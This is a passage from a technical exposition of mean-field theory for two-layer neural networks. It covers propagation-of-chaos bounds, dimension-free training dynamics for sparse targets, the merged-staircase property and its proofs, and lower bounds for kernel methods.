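- A small displacement of a neuron grows by at most a polynomial factor in d and the training time T. Displacing one neuron also has an average effect of at most order 1/T on neurons that are still far from every teacher neuron.
- A neuron close to a teacher neuron feels a pull towards it that is at least proportional to the network's remaining error. This is a form of local strong convexity.
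- For any two teacher neurons, some rotation takes one to the other while leaving the whole problem unchanged.

Under these assumptions, the Wasserstein distance between the finite network's weights and the mean-field distribution is at most a polynomial in d and t, divided by the smaller of √N and √n. The constants also depend on the teacher. Either the teacher must have a bounded number of neurons, or its neurons must span a space of bounded dimension and the activation must be a polynomial.

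Glasgow and colleagues verified the assumptions for Gaussian inputs and targets with a single teacher neuron, f\*(x) = σ(w\*·x), where σ is an even polynomial. The Hermite expansion of σ must have nonnegative coefficients, and its lowest-degree term must have degree k ≥ 4, which is the target's information exponent. The infinite network reaches any fixed error in a time of order d^((k−2)/2), and a finite network stays close to it for that long if it has N ≥ d^(13k) neurons and is trained on n ≥ d^(11k) samples. For k = 4, the time is of order d, and with d = 100 the theorem requires 10^104 neurons and 10^88 samples. It therefore shows that a width and sample size polynomial in d are enough, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of the width.

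The key step shows why a displacement grows only polynomially. Let α = w·w\* be the alignment of a neuron with the teacher, and assume it is positive. While α is small, it grows at a rate of about α^(k−1). Differentiating this, a small displacement δ of α obeys

dδ/dt ≈ (k − 1) α^(k−2) δ = (k − 1) × (dα/dt)/α × δ.

In the solution, δ is proportional to α^(k−1). A typical α starts near 1/√d and cannot exceed 1, so δ grows by a factor of at most about d^((k−1)/2), however long α takes to grow. For k = 4 and d = 10,000, that factor is a million, whereas Grönwall's inequality gives a bound of roughly e^(10,000). A neuron is very sensitive to displacement only while it is moving fast, and that phase is short. Glasgow and colleagues call this property self-concordance.

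Interactions between neurons could still invalidate the result. One neuron might amplify an error by a polynomial factor and pass it to a second that has yet to speed up, which would amplify it again, and so on. The bound of order 1/T on the average effect rules out such chains. It holds here because neurons that are far from the teacher have widely scattered directions and hardly affect one another. Neurons near the teacher interact strongly, so for that phase the proof constructs a measure of the total gap that the interactions cannot increase much.

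The theorem does not cover staircases or products of ±1 inputs, but Glasgow and colleagues simulated both, along with targets whose activation differs from the network's. They compared networks of various widths, starting at 4,096 neurons, with a much wider one. In every case, the squared difference in output fell at least as fast as 1/N once N was large enough. They were looking for a target of this general kind for which propagation of chaos fails, and did not find one. The plotted runs used d = 32, which is too small to establish how the error depends on d.

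Fixing the output weights matters because, if they can grow without limit, an infinite network can learn in a way that no network of polynomial width can imitate. For k = 4 and d = 10,000, for example, a typical neuron starts with an alignment of about 0.01, and fewer than one in 10^22 starts above 0.1. An infinite network still contains neurons this well aligned, and it can fit the target by increasing their output weights exponentially. This takes time of order d^((k−2)/k), which here is √d = 100, whereas a network of polynomial width needs time of order d = 10,000. Over long times, the mean-field limit of a network with trained output weights can therefore predict faster learning than a network of polynomial width can achieve.

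### Bounds for all times

A 2026 successor replaces most of the 2025 assumptions with a condition on how fast the loss falls. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, again fix the output weights but no longer need symmetry, local convexity or a finite set of teacher neurons. Let ℓ(t) be the infinite network's loss at time t, not counting label noise. The velocity of a neuron is proportional to the remaining error, and so is its sensitivity to position, which makes D_i at most a constant C times √ℓ(t). Over the whole of training, gaps therefore grow by a factor of at most

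exp(C ∫ √ℓ(t) dt).

If ℓ(t) falls like t^(−c) with c > 2, the integral is finite even over infinite time. The squared difference in output between the finite and infinite networks then stays below poly(d) · N^(−min(1, c/6)) for all t, where poly(d) is a polynomial in d. The numbers of neurons, samples and steps needed to reach a loss of ε are therefore all polynomial in d/ε. Most earlier bounds that hold for all times relied on adding noise to training, which can make training take exponentially long.

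The theorem limits the gap between the finite and infinite networks' outputs, but not the gaps between their weights. Sampling error can keep pushing neurons in directions that barely affect the output, so the weight gaps may grow indefinitely. The proof tracks these gaps only until a time of about N^(1/6). By then both networks have a small loss. Gradient descent does not increase the finite network's loss afterwards, so both outputs stay close to the target and hence to each other.

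During an initial plateau, however, the loss stays near 1 and the integral grows by about 1 per unit of time, so a plateau of length B contributes a factor exponential in B to the bound. If B is of order log d, this factor is a power of d and the bound remains polynomial. This case includes targets with information exponent 2, which the 2025 theorem leaves out. If B is itself a power of d, as for k ≥ 4, the factor is exponential in a power of d and only the 2025 theorem gives a useful bound.

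One also has to know how fast the loss falls, which has not been proved for most targets. Glasgow and Bruna measured this for four targets of different smoothness that depend on one input, using 32,768 neurons and training both layers up to t = 512. With d = 128, the integral of √ℓ levelled off for all four targets, but with d = 2 it kept growing for the least smooth. They expect the theorem to extend to trained output weights, because a finite integral keeps those weights bounded, but they have not checked every detail of the proof.

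## How does the dynamics become independent of the input dimension?

For a sparse target, only P of the d inputs affect the label, but the mean-field equation tracks d + 1 numbers per neuron. In 2022, Abbe and colleagues showed that P + 2 are enough when d is large and t stays bounded: the output weight, the P weights on the relevant inputs, and the overall size of the other weights.

### The irrelevant inputs cancel out

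We order the inputs so that x = (z, r), where z contains the P relevant inputs and r the other d − P. We also split each neuron's weight vector into w = (u, v), so that w·x = u·z + v·r. This ordering is only notation, and the learning algorithm has no access to it.

Each neuron responds to r through v·r throughout training, but the output of the infinitely wide network does not depend on r. Before training, the entries of v are independent and symmetric around zero, so each neuron (a, u, v) has an equally common mirror image in which one entry v_i has the opposite sign. Changing the sign of the input r_i has the same effect on the network as swapping every neuron with its mirror image. That swap leaves the distribution of neurons unchanged, so the output stays the same.

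Training preserves this symmetry. The labels do not depend on r, and r_i is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If we flip the sign of v_i in every neuron at the start, each neuron then follows the mirror image of its old path. But the flipped starting distribution is identical to the original one, and the mean-field equation has only one solution from a given start. So ρ_t is its own mirror image at every time t, and we can average over r without changing the output:

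f(z; ρ_t) = ∫ a E_r[σ(u·z + v·r)] ρ_t(da, du, dv).

This symmetry, like the rotational symmetry that Mei and colleagues used in 2018, is exact only at infinite width. With d = 100 and P = 4, a neuron has 2⁹⁶ mirror images. A network of 100 neurons cannot contain them all, so its output depends slightly on r.

### Many small weights act like one Gaussian

The average over r still involves all d − P entries of v, but v·r is a sum of many independent terms, each equal to v_i or −v_i with equal probability. This sum has mean zero and variance s², where s = ‖v‖. By the central limit theorem, it has approximately the same distribution as sG, where G is a standard Gaussian variable, as long as every |v_i| is small compared with s. More precisely, if we pair the values of v·r and sG to make the mean distance between them as small as possible, that distance is at most three times the largest |v_i|.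 With d = 10,000 and Gaussian initial weights, s is about 1 and the largest |v_i| is about 0.04.

The approximation would break down if training enlarged a few of the irrelevant weights. To rule this out, consider how v_i moves:

dv_i/dt = a E[(h(z) − f(z)) σ′(u·z + v·r) r_i].

Here h is the target as a function of z. Neither h nor f depends on r_i, so r_i matters only through σ′. Averaging over r_i = +1 and r_i = −1 leaves half the difference between the two values of σ′, which is approximately σ″ times v_i. Hence

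dv_i/dt ≈ v_i × a E[(h(z) − f(z)) σ″(u·z + v·r)].

Each of a neuron's irrelevant weights changes in proportion to its size, with nearly the same factor for all of them. The vector v of these weights therefore changes in length but, to a good approximation, not in direction.

The factor is at most of order 1 + T up to time T, because the output weight a grows at most linearly. Each |v_i| is therefore multiplied by at most e^(K(1+T)T) for some constant K. For fixed T this bound is a constant, so the largest irrelevant weight still shrinks like √(log d/d) as d grows. If T grew with d, this argument would eventually fail, so the Gaussian replacement relies on linear scaling.

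### The equation in P + 2 variables

After the replacement, a neuron has parameters (a, u, s), and the network's output is

f(z; ρ̄) = ∫ a E_G[σ(u·z + sG)] ρ̄(da, du, ds),

where ρ̄ is the distribution of (a, u, s) over neurons. This is an infinitely wide network with only P inputs. The irrelevant inputs survive as random noise of size s inside each neuron, which smooths its activation function. The neurons move according to

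da/dt = E[(h(z) − f(z)) σ(u·z + sG)]

du/dt = a E[(h(z) − f(z)) σ′(u·z + sG) z]

ds/dt = a E[(h(z) − f(z)) σ′(u·z + sG) G].

These equations are the dimension-free dynamics. Their expectations are over the 2^P values of z and one Gaussian variable, and d does not appear in them. For the four-step staircase A, each neuron has 6 parameters, compared with 101 in the mean-field equation at d = 100 and 10,001 at d = 10,000. Using separate step sizes for the two layers multiplies the right-hand sides by constants, and penalizing large weights adds decay terms.

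*Learning latent low-dimensional functions with neural networks* (Misiakiewicz, 2023) describes the result as an effective dynamics over summary statistics of the weights and the data. This dynamics is still a Wasserstein gradient flow of the expected squared loss, but over distributions in P + 2 dimensions instead of d + 1.

The starting point also simplifies as d grows. The vector u has only P entries, each of size about 1/√d, so its initial length is about √(P/d). For P = 4, this is 0.2 at d = 100 and 0.02 at d = 10,000. In the limit, u starts at exactly zero. The vector v has d − P entries, and their growing number offsets their shrinking size, so s starts at a constant.

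In the limit, all neurons therefore start with the same u and s and differ only in a. Since the flow is deterministic, the initial value of a determines a neuron's whole path, and at any time the neurons lie along a single curve in the (P + 2)-dimensional space. One can solve the equation numerically by following a few hundred neurons with different starting values of a, and the amount of computation this takes does not depend on d.

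Starting at u = 0 ignores the small random weights that a real network initially has on the relevant inputs. Over a bounded time, training can amplify the resulting error only by a constant factor, so the error vanishes as d grows.

### The first moments of training on a staircase

If u starts at zero, something has to move it. The three-step staircase h = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ shows how this happens. Following Abbe and colleagues, hold the output weights a fixed at first and start with v = 0, so that s = 0. Then s stays at zero, because s, like each v_i, moves in proportion to its own size. If a is uniform on [−1, 1], the initial output is zero too, and we can neglect it for short times. Each weight then obeys

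du_k/dt ≈ a E[h(z) z_k σ′(u·z)].

While u is small, we can expand σ′ around zero:

σ′(u·z) = σ′(0) + σ″(0)(u·z) + ½σ‴(0)(u·z)² + …

Averaging this against a monomial picks out the terms that contain the same monomial. To leading order, the constant 1 gives σ′(0), z₁ gives σ″(0)u₁, and z₁z₂ gives σ‴(0)u₁u₂.

For the first weight, h·z₁ = 1 + z₂ + z₂z₃, because z₁² = 1. The constant gives σ′(0), while the other two terms give products of weights that are still tiny. So u₁ grows at the steady rate aσ′(0).

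For the second weight, h·z₂ = z₁z₂ + z₁ + z₁z₃. This has no constant term, so u₂ does not move at time zero. The largest contribution is σ″(0)u₁, which comes from the z₁ term and so from the monomial z₁z₂ in h. This contribution is zero until u₁ starts to grow.

For the third weight, h·z₃ = z₁z₃ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂. The first two terms give contributions that contain u₃ itself, so they cannot start its growth. The last gives σ‴(0)u₁u₂, which is nonzero once both earlier weights have moved. Integrating the three equations in turn gives:

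| Weight | Rate of growth | Size at time t | Example at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | aσ′(0) | aσ′(0) t | 0.1 |
| u₂ | aσ″(0) u₁ | ½a²σ′(0)σ″(0) t² | 0.005 |
| u₃ | aσ‴(0) u₁u₂ | ⅛a⁴σ′(0)²σ″(0)σ‴(0) t⁴ | 0.0000125 |

The examples take a and all three derivatives to be 1. Abbe and colleagues proved that these formulas are accurate up to a relative error of order t, even when the effect of the network's own output is included. In a longer staircase, u₄ grows at a rate proportional to u₁u₂u₃, which is of order t⁷, so u₄ is of order t⁸. The exponent doubles with every step because each new weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of all the earlier ones.

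If we remove the lower steps and keep only z₁z₂z₃, the rate for u₁ becomes aσ‴(0)u₂u₃, and the rates for u₂ and u₃ have the same form. All three rates are zero at u = 0, so u stays there. Misiakiewicz makes the same comparison with two inputs. With z₁z₂ alone, the dynamics are stuck at a saddle point of the loss, and adding z₁ lets them escape.

The growth also depends on the activation function. If σ′(0), σ″(0) or σ‴(0) is zero, the growth stops at the corresponding step, at least to leading order. For a staircase with P steps, Abbe and colleagues assume that σ(0) and the first P derivatives at zero are all nonzero. Their proof uses the assumption about σ(0) in a second phase of training, in which only the output weights change.

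The ordinary sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) does not satisfy this condition, because its graph is symmetric about the point (0, ½) and so σ″(0) = 0. With this activation and no bias terms, u₂ and u₃ stay at exactly zero for this staircase, and the network learns nothing beyond z₁. The same is true of tanh. Shifting the sigmoid sideways by ½ moves the point of symmetry away from x = 0 and gives σ′(0) ≈ 0.235, σ″(0) ≈ 0.058 and σ‴(0) ≈ −0.096. When s is positive, the condition applies to the derivatives of the smoothed activation, but the symmetry of the unshifted sigmoid causes the same problem.

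### How closely SGD follows the equation

Abbe and colleagues compared SGD with the dimension-free dynamics in a simulation of the four-step staircase A, with d = N = 100, batches of 150 and a step size of ½. The activation was the sigmoid shifted by ½. They drew the initial output weights uniformly from [−1, 1] and the initial first-layer weights from a Gaussian, and did not penalize large weights. They ran SGD ten times and estimated the test error and the Fourier coefficients from 300 test samples.

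The numerical solution of the equation stayed close to the average of the ten runs until the target was fitted. The test error fell from about 4 to nearly zero. It started near 4 because A has four monomials with coefficient 1 and the untrained output is close to zero.

The early-time calculation helps explain why the monomials appeared in order of length, from z₁ to z₁z₂z₃z₄. To leading order, the network's coefficient on z₁⋯z_k is the k-th derivative of σ at zero times the average of a·u₁⋯u_k over neurons. For the four monomials of A, this coefficient therefore grows like t, t³, t⁷ and t¹⁵. These powers hold only at the very start, with a held fixed and s = 0. By the time the later monomials appear in the simulation, the output is far from zero and all parameters have moved, so predicting when they appear requires the numerical solution.

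Misiakiewicz plots the same comparison on a logarithmic time axis that extends to about t = 1,000. With a step size of ½ and batches of 150, reaching that time takes 2,000 steps and 300,000 samples, or 3,000 samples per input dimension. The number of samples grows linearly with d, but the constant can be large. The small derivatives of the shifted sigmoid are probably part of the reason it is large here.

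### Losses other than the squared loss

The squared loss enters the derivation only through the error h(z) − f(z). For a general loss ℓ(f, y), the corresponding factor is −ℓ′(f, y), where ℓ′ is the derivative with respect to the prediction f. In 2024, Joshi and colleagues derived the dimension-free dynamics with this factor in place of the error. The symmetry argument still works because the label depends on x only through z, and the Gaussian replacement does not depend on the loss.

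Their network is slightly more general. Each neuron has a trainable bias added to w·x, and the output has a trainable offset, which together bring the number of variables to P + 4. Besides the conditions of the 2022 theorem on the activation, step sizes and initial weights, they assume that

- ℓ is twice differentiable in the prediction,
- |ℓ′(f, y)| ≤ K(1 + |f|), so the derivative grows at most linearly, and
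- |ℓ″(f, y)| ≤ K.

The bound on ℓ″ ensures that a small error in the output causes only a small error in the neurons' velocities, which keeps SGD close to its limit. Under these assumptions, for any fixed T, the difference in test error between SGD and the dimension-free dynamics goes to zero as d and N grow and ηd/b shrinks.

The theorem covers the squared loss with bounded labels and the logistic loss for classification. It does not cover the absolute loss |f − y|, which has a kink at f = y, or the exponential loss e^(−fy), whose derivative grows too fast. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless solved the equation numerically for the absolute loss and compared the solution with SGD. They also give a smooth loss that satisfies the assumptions, (f − y) arcsinh(f − y), which resembles the squared loss for small errors and grows only slightly faster than the absolute loss for large ones.

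The choice of loss can decide whether u leaves zero. Take the target B = z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₄ + z₁z₃z₄ + z₂z₃z₄, and suppose that the network's output starts at zero. The initial velocity of u₁ is then proportional to the average of φ(y)z₁, where φ(y) = −ℓ′(0, y). For each of these losses φ is an odd function, and summing over the 16 values of z gives

E[φ(y)z₁] = (φ(4) − 2φ(2))/8.

The expression is zero for the squared loss, where φ(y) is proportional to y. It is −⅛ for the absolute loss, where φ(y) is the sign of y, and about −0.20 for the arcsinh loss. By symmetry, the same values hold for the other three relevant inputs. The squared loss therefore leaves all four weights at zero, while the other two losses move them immediately.

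### Reductions for Gaussian inputs

Theorists have also reduced SGD to low-dimensional equations when the inputs are Gaussian and the target depends on only a few directions. Each weight vector again splits into u, the part along those directions, and v, the part perpendicular to them. The central limit theorem is unnecessary here because v·r is exactly Gaussian for any v.

The older equations of this kind describe networks with a fixed number of neurons. In these networks the irrelevant inputs do not cancel, so the expected loss also depends on how similar the irrelevant parts of different neurons are. The equations must therefore include the dot product of every pair of weight vectors. For 100 neurons and one relevant direction, they include 5,050 dot products and squared lengths, plus 100 overlaps with the relevant direction. The dimension-free dynamics do not need the pairwise dot products,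 because infinite width removes r from the output.

The length of v is not always enough, as Demir and Doğan (2026) show in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*. They studied online SGD with one sample per step, and with width and number of steps both proportional to d. Each step moves the irrelevant part of every neuron along the same random vector, the irrelevant part of the current sample. The neurons move different distances, but these distances are correlated because they all depend on the same error. The correlated movements add up, so the irrelevant parts of different neurons partly align. The output then varies with the irrelevant inputs, which increases the test error.

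A test of this used d = N = 1,000, a ReLU network and a target equal to tanh of the input's projection onto one direction. At the start, no single direction accounted for more than about 0.4% of the total squared length of the irrelevant weights. After 2,000 steps, one direction accounted for about 5.5%.

The step size explains why this is consistent with the dimension-free dynamics. In that experiment ηd/b was 0.8, so noise in the updates still made up a substantial part of each neuron's movement. The dimension-free limit requires ηd/b to go to zero, and the noise accumulated by a fixed time t then goes to zero too. Only the average motion remains, in which v keeps its direction and changes only its length. Demir and Doğan also trained a version of the network with the direction of each v frozen, and it reached a lower test error than ordinary SGD. Freezing v requires knowing which part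 of each weight vector is irrelevant, so one cannot use this as a training method when the relevant directions are unknown.

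## Which sparse targets can be learned from a number of samples proportional to the dimension?

Under the squared loss, whether a sparse target can be learned from this many samples depends almost entirely on which monomials it contains. In the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, each weight starts to grow only after the earlier ones have moved, while z₁z₂z₃ on its own leaves all three weights at zero. In 2022, Abbe and colleagues formalized this as the merged-staircase property, and proved that every strongly learnable target has the property and that almost every target with it is strongly learnable.

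### The merged-staircase property

A target has the merged-staircase property if its monomials with nonzero Fourier coefficients can be ordered so that each contains at most one input not in any earlier one.

A target can be checked by marking its inputs, starting with none marked. Each step picks any remaining monomial with at most one unmarked input and marks all its inputs, until no such monomial remains. The order of the picks does not affect where the procedure stops, because marking more inputs never disqualifies another monomial. The target has the property if every monomial has been picked.

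| Target | Monomials picked | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| A = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | all, shortest first | none |
| majority of three, ½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − z₁z₂z₃) | all, shortest first | none |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₃z₄ | all, from left to right | none |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | all, shortest first | none |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ | z₁, z₁z₂ | z₃z₄ |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ | z₁ | z₁z₂z₃ |
| B = z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₄ + z₁z₃z₄ + z₂z₃z₄ | none | all four |
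| C = z₁z₂z₃ | none | z₁z₂z₃ |

The fourth target shows what "merged" means. The original staircase property of 2021 required every monomial with two or more inputs to extend a single other monomial by one input, and z₁z₂z₃z₄ does not do this here. The merged version requires only that the earlier monomials together contain all but one of that monomial's inputs.

The sizes of the nonzero coefficients do not affect whether a target has the property. Adding 0.01z₁z₂ to z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ gives it the property, and the result is strongly learnable. But the early growth of both u₂ and u₃ is proportional to the coefficient of z₁z₂, so at a given early time these weights are 100 times smaller than they would be with a coefficient of 1. The number of samples needed is still proportional to d, but with a larger constant.

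### Why the property is necessary

A target is strongly learnable exactly when the dimension-free dynamics, with suitable step sizes and weight penalties, can bring the test error arbitrarily close to zero. To prove that the merged-staircase property is necessary for strong learnability, it is therefore enough to show that the error of these dynamics stays above some positive value when the target lacks the property.

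For typical activations, some distribution of neurons fits the target as closely as we like, but the dynamics may not reach it from u = 0. The global convergence theorem of Chizat and Bach does not guarantee that they will, because it requires initial first-layer weights spread over all of weight space.

Take h = z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, and suppose that u₂ = u₃ = 0 in every neuron, as at the start. Then neither the network's output f nor the factor σ′ depends on z₂ or z₃, and

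du₂/dt = a E[(z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ − f(z₁)) σ′(u₁z₁ + sG) z₂].

Multiplying the bracket by z₂ gives z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ − f(z₁)z₂, since z₂² = 1. If we hold z₁ and G fixed and average over z₂ and z₃, all three terms vanish. The velocity of u₂ is therefore zero, and the same calculation shows that the velocity of u₃ is zero. A path on which both weights stay at zero solves the equation, and training follows this path because the equation has only one solution from a given start. The weight u₁ grows, because h·z₁ = 1 + z₂z₃ has a constant term. The network can learn z₁, but its coefficient on z₁z₂z₃ remains zero and its test error never falls below 1.

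For a general target, let Ω be the set of relevant inputs that the marking procedure never reaches, and let m(t) be the largest |u_i| over all i in Ω and all neurons. Every leftover monomial contains at least two inputs from Ω. Multiplying it by one of them, z_i, still leaves another, z_j, and the average is nonzero only if σ′ depends on z_j as well. That dependence is at most proportional to u_j. Abbe and colleagues used this to show that

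|du_i/dt| ≤ K(1 + t)² m(t) for every i in Ω.

Since m(0) = 0, Grönwall's inequality gives m(t) = 0 for all t. The test error is therefore at least the sum of the squared coefficients of the leftover monomials. The sum is 1 for z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ and for C. For B it is 4, which is the error from always predicting zero. The lower bound holds for any activation, step sizes, penalties and initial output weights that satisfy the regularity conditions.

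This argument applies to the limit of infinite d. At finite d, SGD can eventually learn these targets, but the time required grows with d. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) proved a version of the necessity result for gradient-descent training, using an argument based on permutations of the inputs.

### Training in two phases

Proving that a target is strongly learnable requires only one training schedule that works. Abbe and colleagues chose a schedule that first finds the support and then fits the target. As in the early-time calculation, all first-layer weights start at zero and the output weights a are uniform on [−1, 1]. In the first phase, only the first layer trains, and each neuron's first-layer weights end up as a function u(a) of its output weight. In the second phase, the first layer is frozen and only the output weights train.

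The second phase is a kernel method on P inputs. Its kernel K(z, z′) is the average of σ(u(a)·z) σ(u(a)·z′) over a. Since each input is ±1, K is a 2^P × 2^P matrix. If its smallest eigenvalue λ is positive, the squared error falls at least as fast as e^(−λt). If λ = 0, some nonzero function g is uncorrelated with the output of every neuron, and the second phase cannot remove an error of that form. The second phase is therefore guaranteed to remove all of the error only if the first phase produces neurons diverse enough to rule out such a g.

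For a staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁⋯z_P, one can see this directly from the early-time growth. With P = 3, the weights u₁, u₂ and u₃ of a neuron are proportional to a, a² and a⁴ to leading order. The neuron's correlation with a monomial is proportional to the product of the corresponding weights:

| Monomial | 1 | z₁ | z₂ | z₁z₂ | z₃ | z₁z₃ | z₂z₃ | z₁z₂z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

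The three inputs contribute 1, 2 and 4 to the exponent, so the eight monomials have distinct exponents from 0 to 7. A function g that is uncorrelated with every neuron would give a polynomial in a with nonzero coefficients that vanishes on [−1, 1], which is impossible. Higher-order corrections do not change this if the first phase is short enough. So λ > 0, and the second phase can fit any function of the three inputs. Only the first phase needs the staircase structure.

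Staircases are provably strongly learnable for any nonzero coefficients if the activation σ is smooth enough and σ and its first P derivatives are all nonzero at zero.

This schedule's training time does not depend on d, but it can be very long. Suppose P = 3, the first phase lasts until t = 0.1, and all coefficients and derivatives equal 1. Then u₁u₂u₃ is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ for the neuron with a = 1, and λ is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the second phase could take more than 10¹⁷ units of time. The simulations of the longer staircase A trained both layers together and needed far less time.

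### From staircases to almost every merged staircase

With other monomials, the leading powers can coincide. For example, if the target contains both z₁ and z₂, u₁ and u₂ are both proportional to a at early times. To leading order, some combination of z₁ and z₂ is then uncorrelated with every neuron, and only smaller terms distinguish the two inputs. Tracking these terms for every set of monomials would be impractical, so Abbe and colleagues used an algebraic argument instead.

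Any 2^P output weights a₁, a₂, … define a square matrix whose entry in row z and column j is σ(u(a_j)·z). If some nonzero g were uncorrelated with every neuron, this matrix would be singular for every choice of output weights. So to prove λ > 0, it is enough to find one choice that makes the determinant nonzero.

Now let σ be a polynomial and let the first phase consist of P gradient steps, each with a batch of order d samples. If the steps are small, the network's output has little effect on them, so we can ignore it. Then every weight u_i(a) is a polynomial in a and the target's coefficients, so the determinant is a polynomial in the output weights and those coefficients. A polynomial is either identically zero or nonzero at almost every point. The problem therefore reduces to showing that the determinant is not identically zero, a task known as polynomial identity testing.

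The activation σ(x) = (1 + x)^L makes this possible. The rows of the matrix are then L-th powers of the polynomials 1 + u(a)·z, one for each of the 2^P values of z. Newman and Slater proved in 1979 that the L-th powers of m non-constant polynomials are linearly independent if L ≥ 8m² and none of the polynomials is a constant multiple of another. Here m = 2^P, so L = 2^(8P) is more than large enough.

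The remaining step is to show that different values of z give different polynomials. The merged-staircase property ensures that every u_i(a) becomes nonzero within P steps, and that the leading term of each contains a different product of the target's coefficients. Two values of z can then give the same polynomial only if the coefficients satisfy some special equation.

For a fixed set of monomials with the merged-staircase property, the resulting theorem covers all choices of coefficients except a set of zero volume. The activation equals (1 + x)^L for x between −1 and 1 and is bounded elsewhere. The inputs to the neurons stay between −1 and 1 throughout the first phase.

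Nobody would use such an activation in practice, since L is about 4.3 billion for P = 4. The theorem also holds for almost every polynomial activation of degree L or higher. Abbe and colleagues also proved a version for smooth activations that satisfy the same condition at zero as for staircases, but it requires a small random change to the activation between the two phases. They called this step unnatural and needed it only for the proof.

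### Symmetric targets that get stuck

Some targets with the merged-staircase property are real exceptions. One is h = z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄, which is unchanged if we swap z₁ with z₂ and z₃ with z₄ simultaneously. All neurons start at u = 0, which has the same symmetry, so the dynamics keep u₁ = u₂ and u₃ = u₄ in every neuron. Each neuron therefore depends on z only through the sums z₁ + z₂ and z₃ + z₄.

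The network's output then has more symmetry than the target. It does not change if we swap z₁ and z₂ but leave z₃ and z₄ alone, so its coefficients on z₁z₃, z₂z₃, z₁z₄ and z₂z₄ all equal some value c. In the target, the coefficients of z₁z₃ and z₂z₄ are 1 and the other two are 0. These four monomials therefore contribute 2(1 − c)² + 2c² to the test error. This contribution is smallest at c = ½, where it equals 1, so the test error is at least 1 for any activation and step size.

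Some symmetric targets, such as z₁ + z₂, are strongly learnable. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃ is harder. Permuting its inputs leaves it unchanged, so u₁ = u₂ = u₃ in every neuron. Neurons with equal weights could in principle fit this target, because it depends only on the sum X = z₁ + z₂ + z₃ and equals (X³ − X)/6. In a numerical solution with a shifted sigmoid, however, the error stayed well above zero. When Abbe and colleagues changed the coefficients of z₂ and z₃ to 0.99 and 1.01, the dynamics learned the target. It is hard to check whether another activation or initial distribution would make the symmetric version learnable.

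The exceptions have zero volume, but they can include the most obvious functions. The majority function of three inputs has equal coefficients on z₁, z₂ and z₃, so a theorem about almost all coefficients does not settle whether it is strongly learnable. Abbe and colleagues noted that symmetric targets arise naturally in applications. They did not characterise the exceptional set, which may also include asymmetric targets.

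### The lower bound for linear methods

A linear method with q features trained on n samples predicts with a combination of at most min(n, q) functions. These functions depend on the features and the sampled inputs but not on the labels, so they are the same for every target.

Suppose the target is a product of k unknown inputs. There are (d choose k) such products, and any two are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations between all the products and any function with mean square 1 add up to at most 1. A combination of r fixed functions can therefore account for at most a fraction r/(d choose k) of the target, on average over the possible targets. For k = 3 and d = 100, halving the average test error takes at least 80,850 samples and 80,850 features.

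When the target has several monomials, the same argument applies to its largest ones. If m of them contain k inputs, then removing a fraction η of the error in that part of the target, averaged over all supports, requires

min(n, q) ≥ (η/m) × (d choose k).

For fixed k this is of order d^k, and kernel methods attain that order. For the staircase A with d = 100, halving the error in the four-input term alone takes about 1.96 million samples. For almost every target with the merged-staircase property and a monomial of two or more inputs, the required number of samples therefore grows faster with d for kernel methods than for the network, which needs only order d.

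The gap becomes superpolynomial if the staircase gets longer as d grows. Scale the P-step staircase so that its mean square is 1. Abbe and colleagues proved that reducing the average error of a linear method to 1 − η requires

min(n, q) ≥ (η/2) × (d choose ⌊ηP/2⌋),

where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. With P = 40 and d = 10,000, halving the error takes at least 7 × 10³² samples. If P goes to infinity with d, however slowly, the requirement eventually exceeds every fixed power of d.

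A network can still learn from a polynomial number of samples, but the available guarantee applies only when P grows extremely slowly with d. The proof technique requires on the order of e^(e^P) × d samples for a fixed error, which is polynomial in d only if P is at most about log log d. Even for d = 10¹⁰⁰, log log d is 5.4. The separation therefore concerns growth rates and does not imply that a two-layer network would learn the forty-step staircase.

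In 2022, Abbe and colleagues showed that e^(O(P)) is enough if the target contains every relevant input as a monomial of its own. They conjectured that two-layer networks always have an exponential dependence on P and that a polynomial dependence requires deeper networks. They also expected that the number of earlier monomials that combine to make a new one, which the merged-staircase property ignores, would matter as P grows.

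*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) draws a similar distinction within a wider class, the hierarchical staircase functions, which it describes by a depth and a local degree. The original staircases of 2021 have local degree 2, and their depth can grow with their largest monomial. A merged staircase in k inputs belongs to the class with depth 2 but local degree k. When the number of relevant inputs grows with d, some merged staircases have no constant local degree.

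### Gaussian inputs and an unknown subspace

Rotating Gaussian inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, so no set of coordinates is special. The natural counterpart of a sparse target is then a polynomial h that depends only on the projection of x onto an unknown P-dimensional subspace V. Chen and Ge (2024) looked for the counterpart of the merged-staircase property for these polynomials in *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input*.

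One cannot simply reuse the original definition, because its answer depends on the choice of axes. Take the target z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄ again, and rotate the axes to

y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, y₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, y₃ = (z₃ + z₄)/√2, y₄ = (z₃ − z₄)/√2.

In these coordinates the target is √2y₁ + y₁y₃ + y₂y₄, which has the same form as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄. The last term, y₂y₄, introduces two new coordinates at once, so the property, which holds along the original axes, fails along the rotated ones.

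Chen and Ge replaced the ordering of monomials with a condition on the forces that act on a neuron. Let S be a subspace of V, and split z into its component z_S in S and the remainder z_⊥. The target has the reflective property with respect to S if

E[h(z) σ′(c + q·z_⊥) z_S] = 0 for every number c and every vector q.

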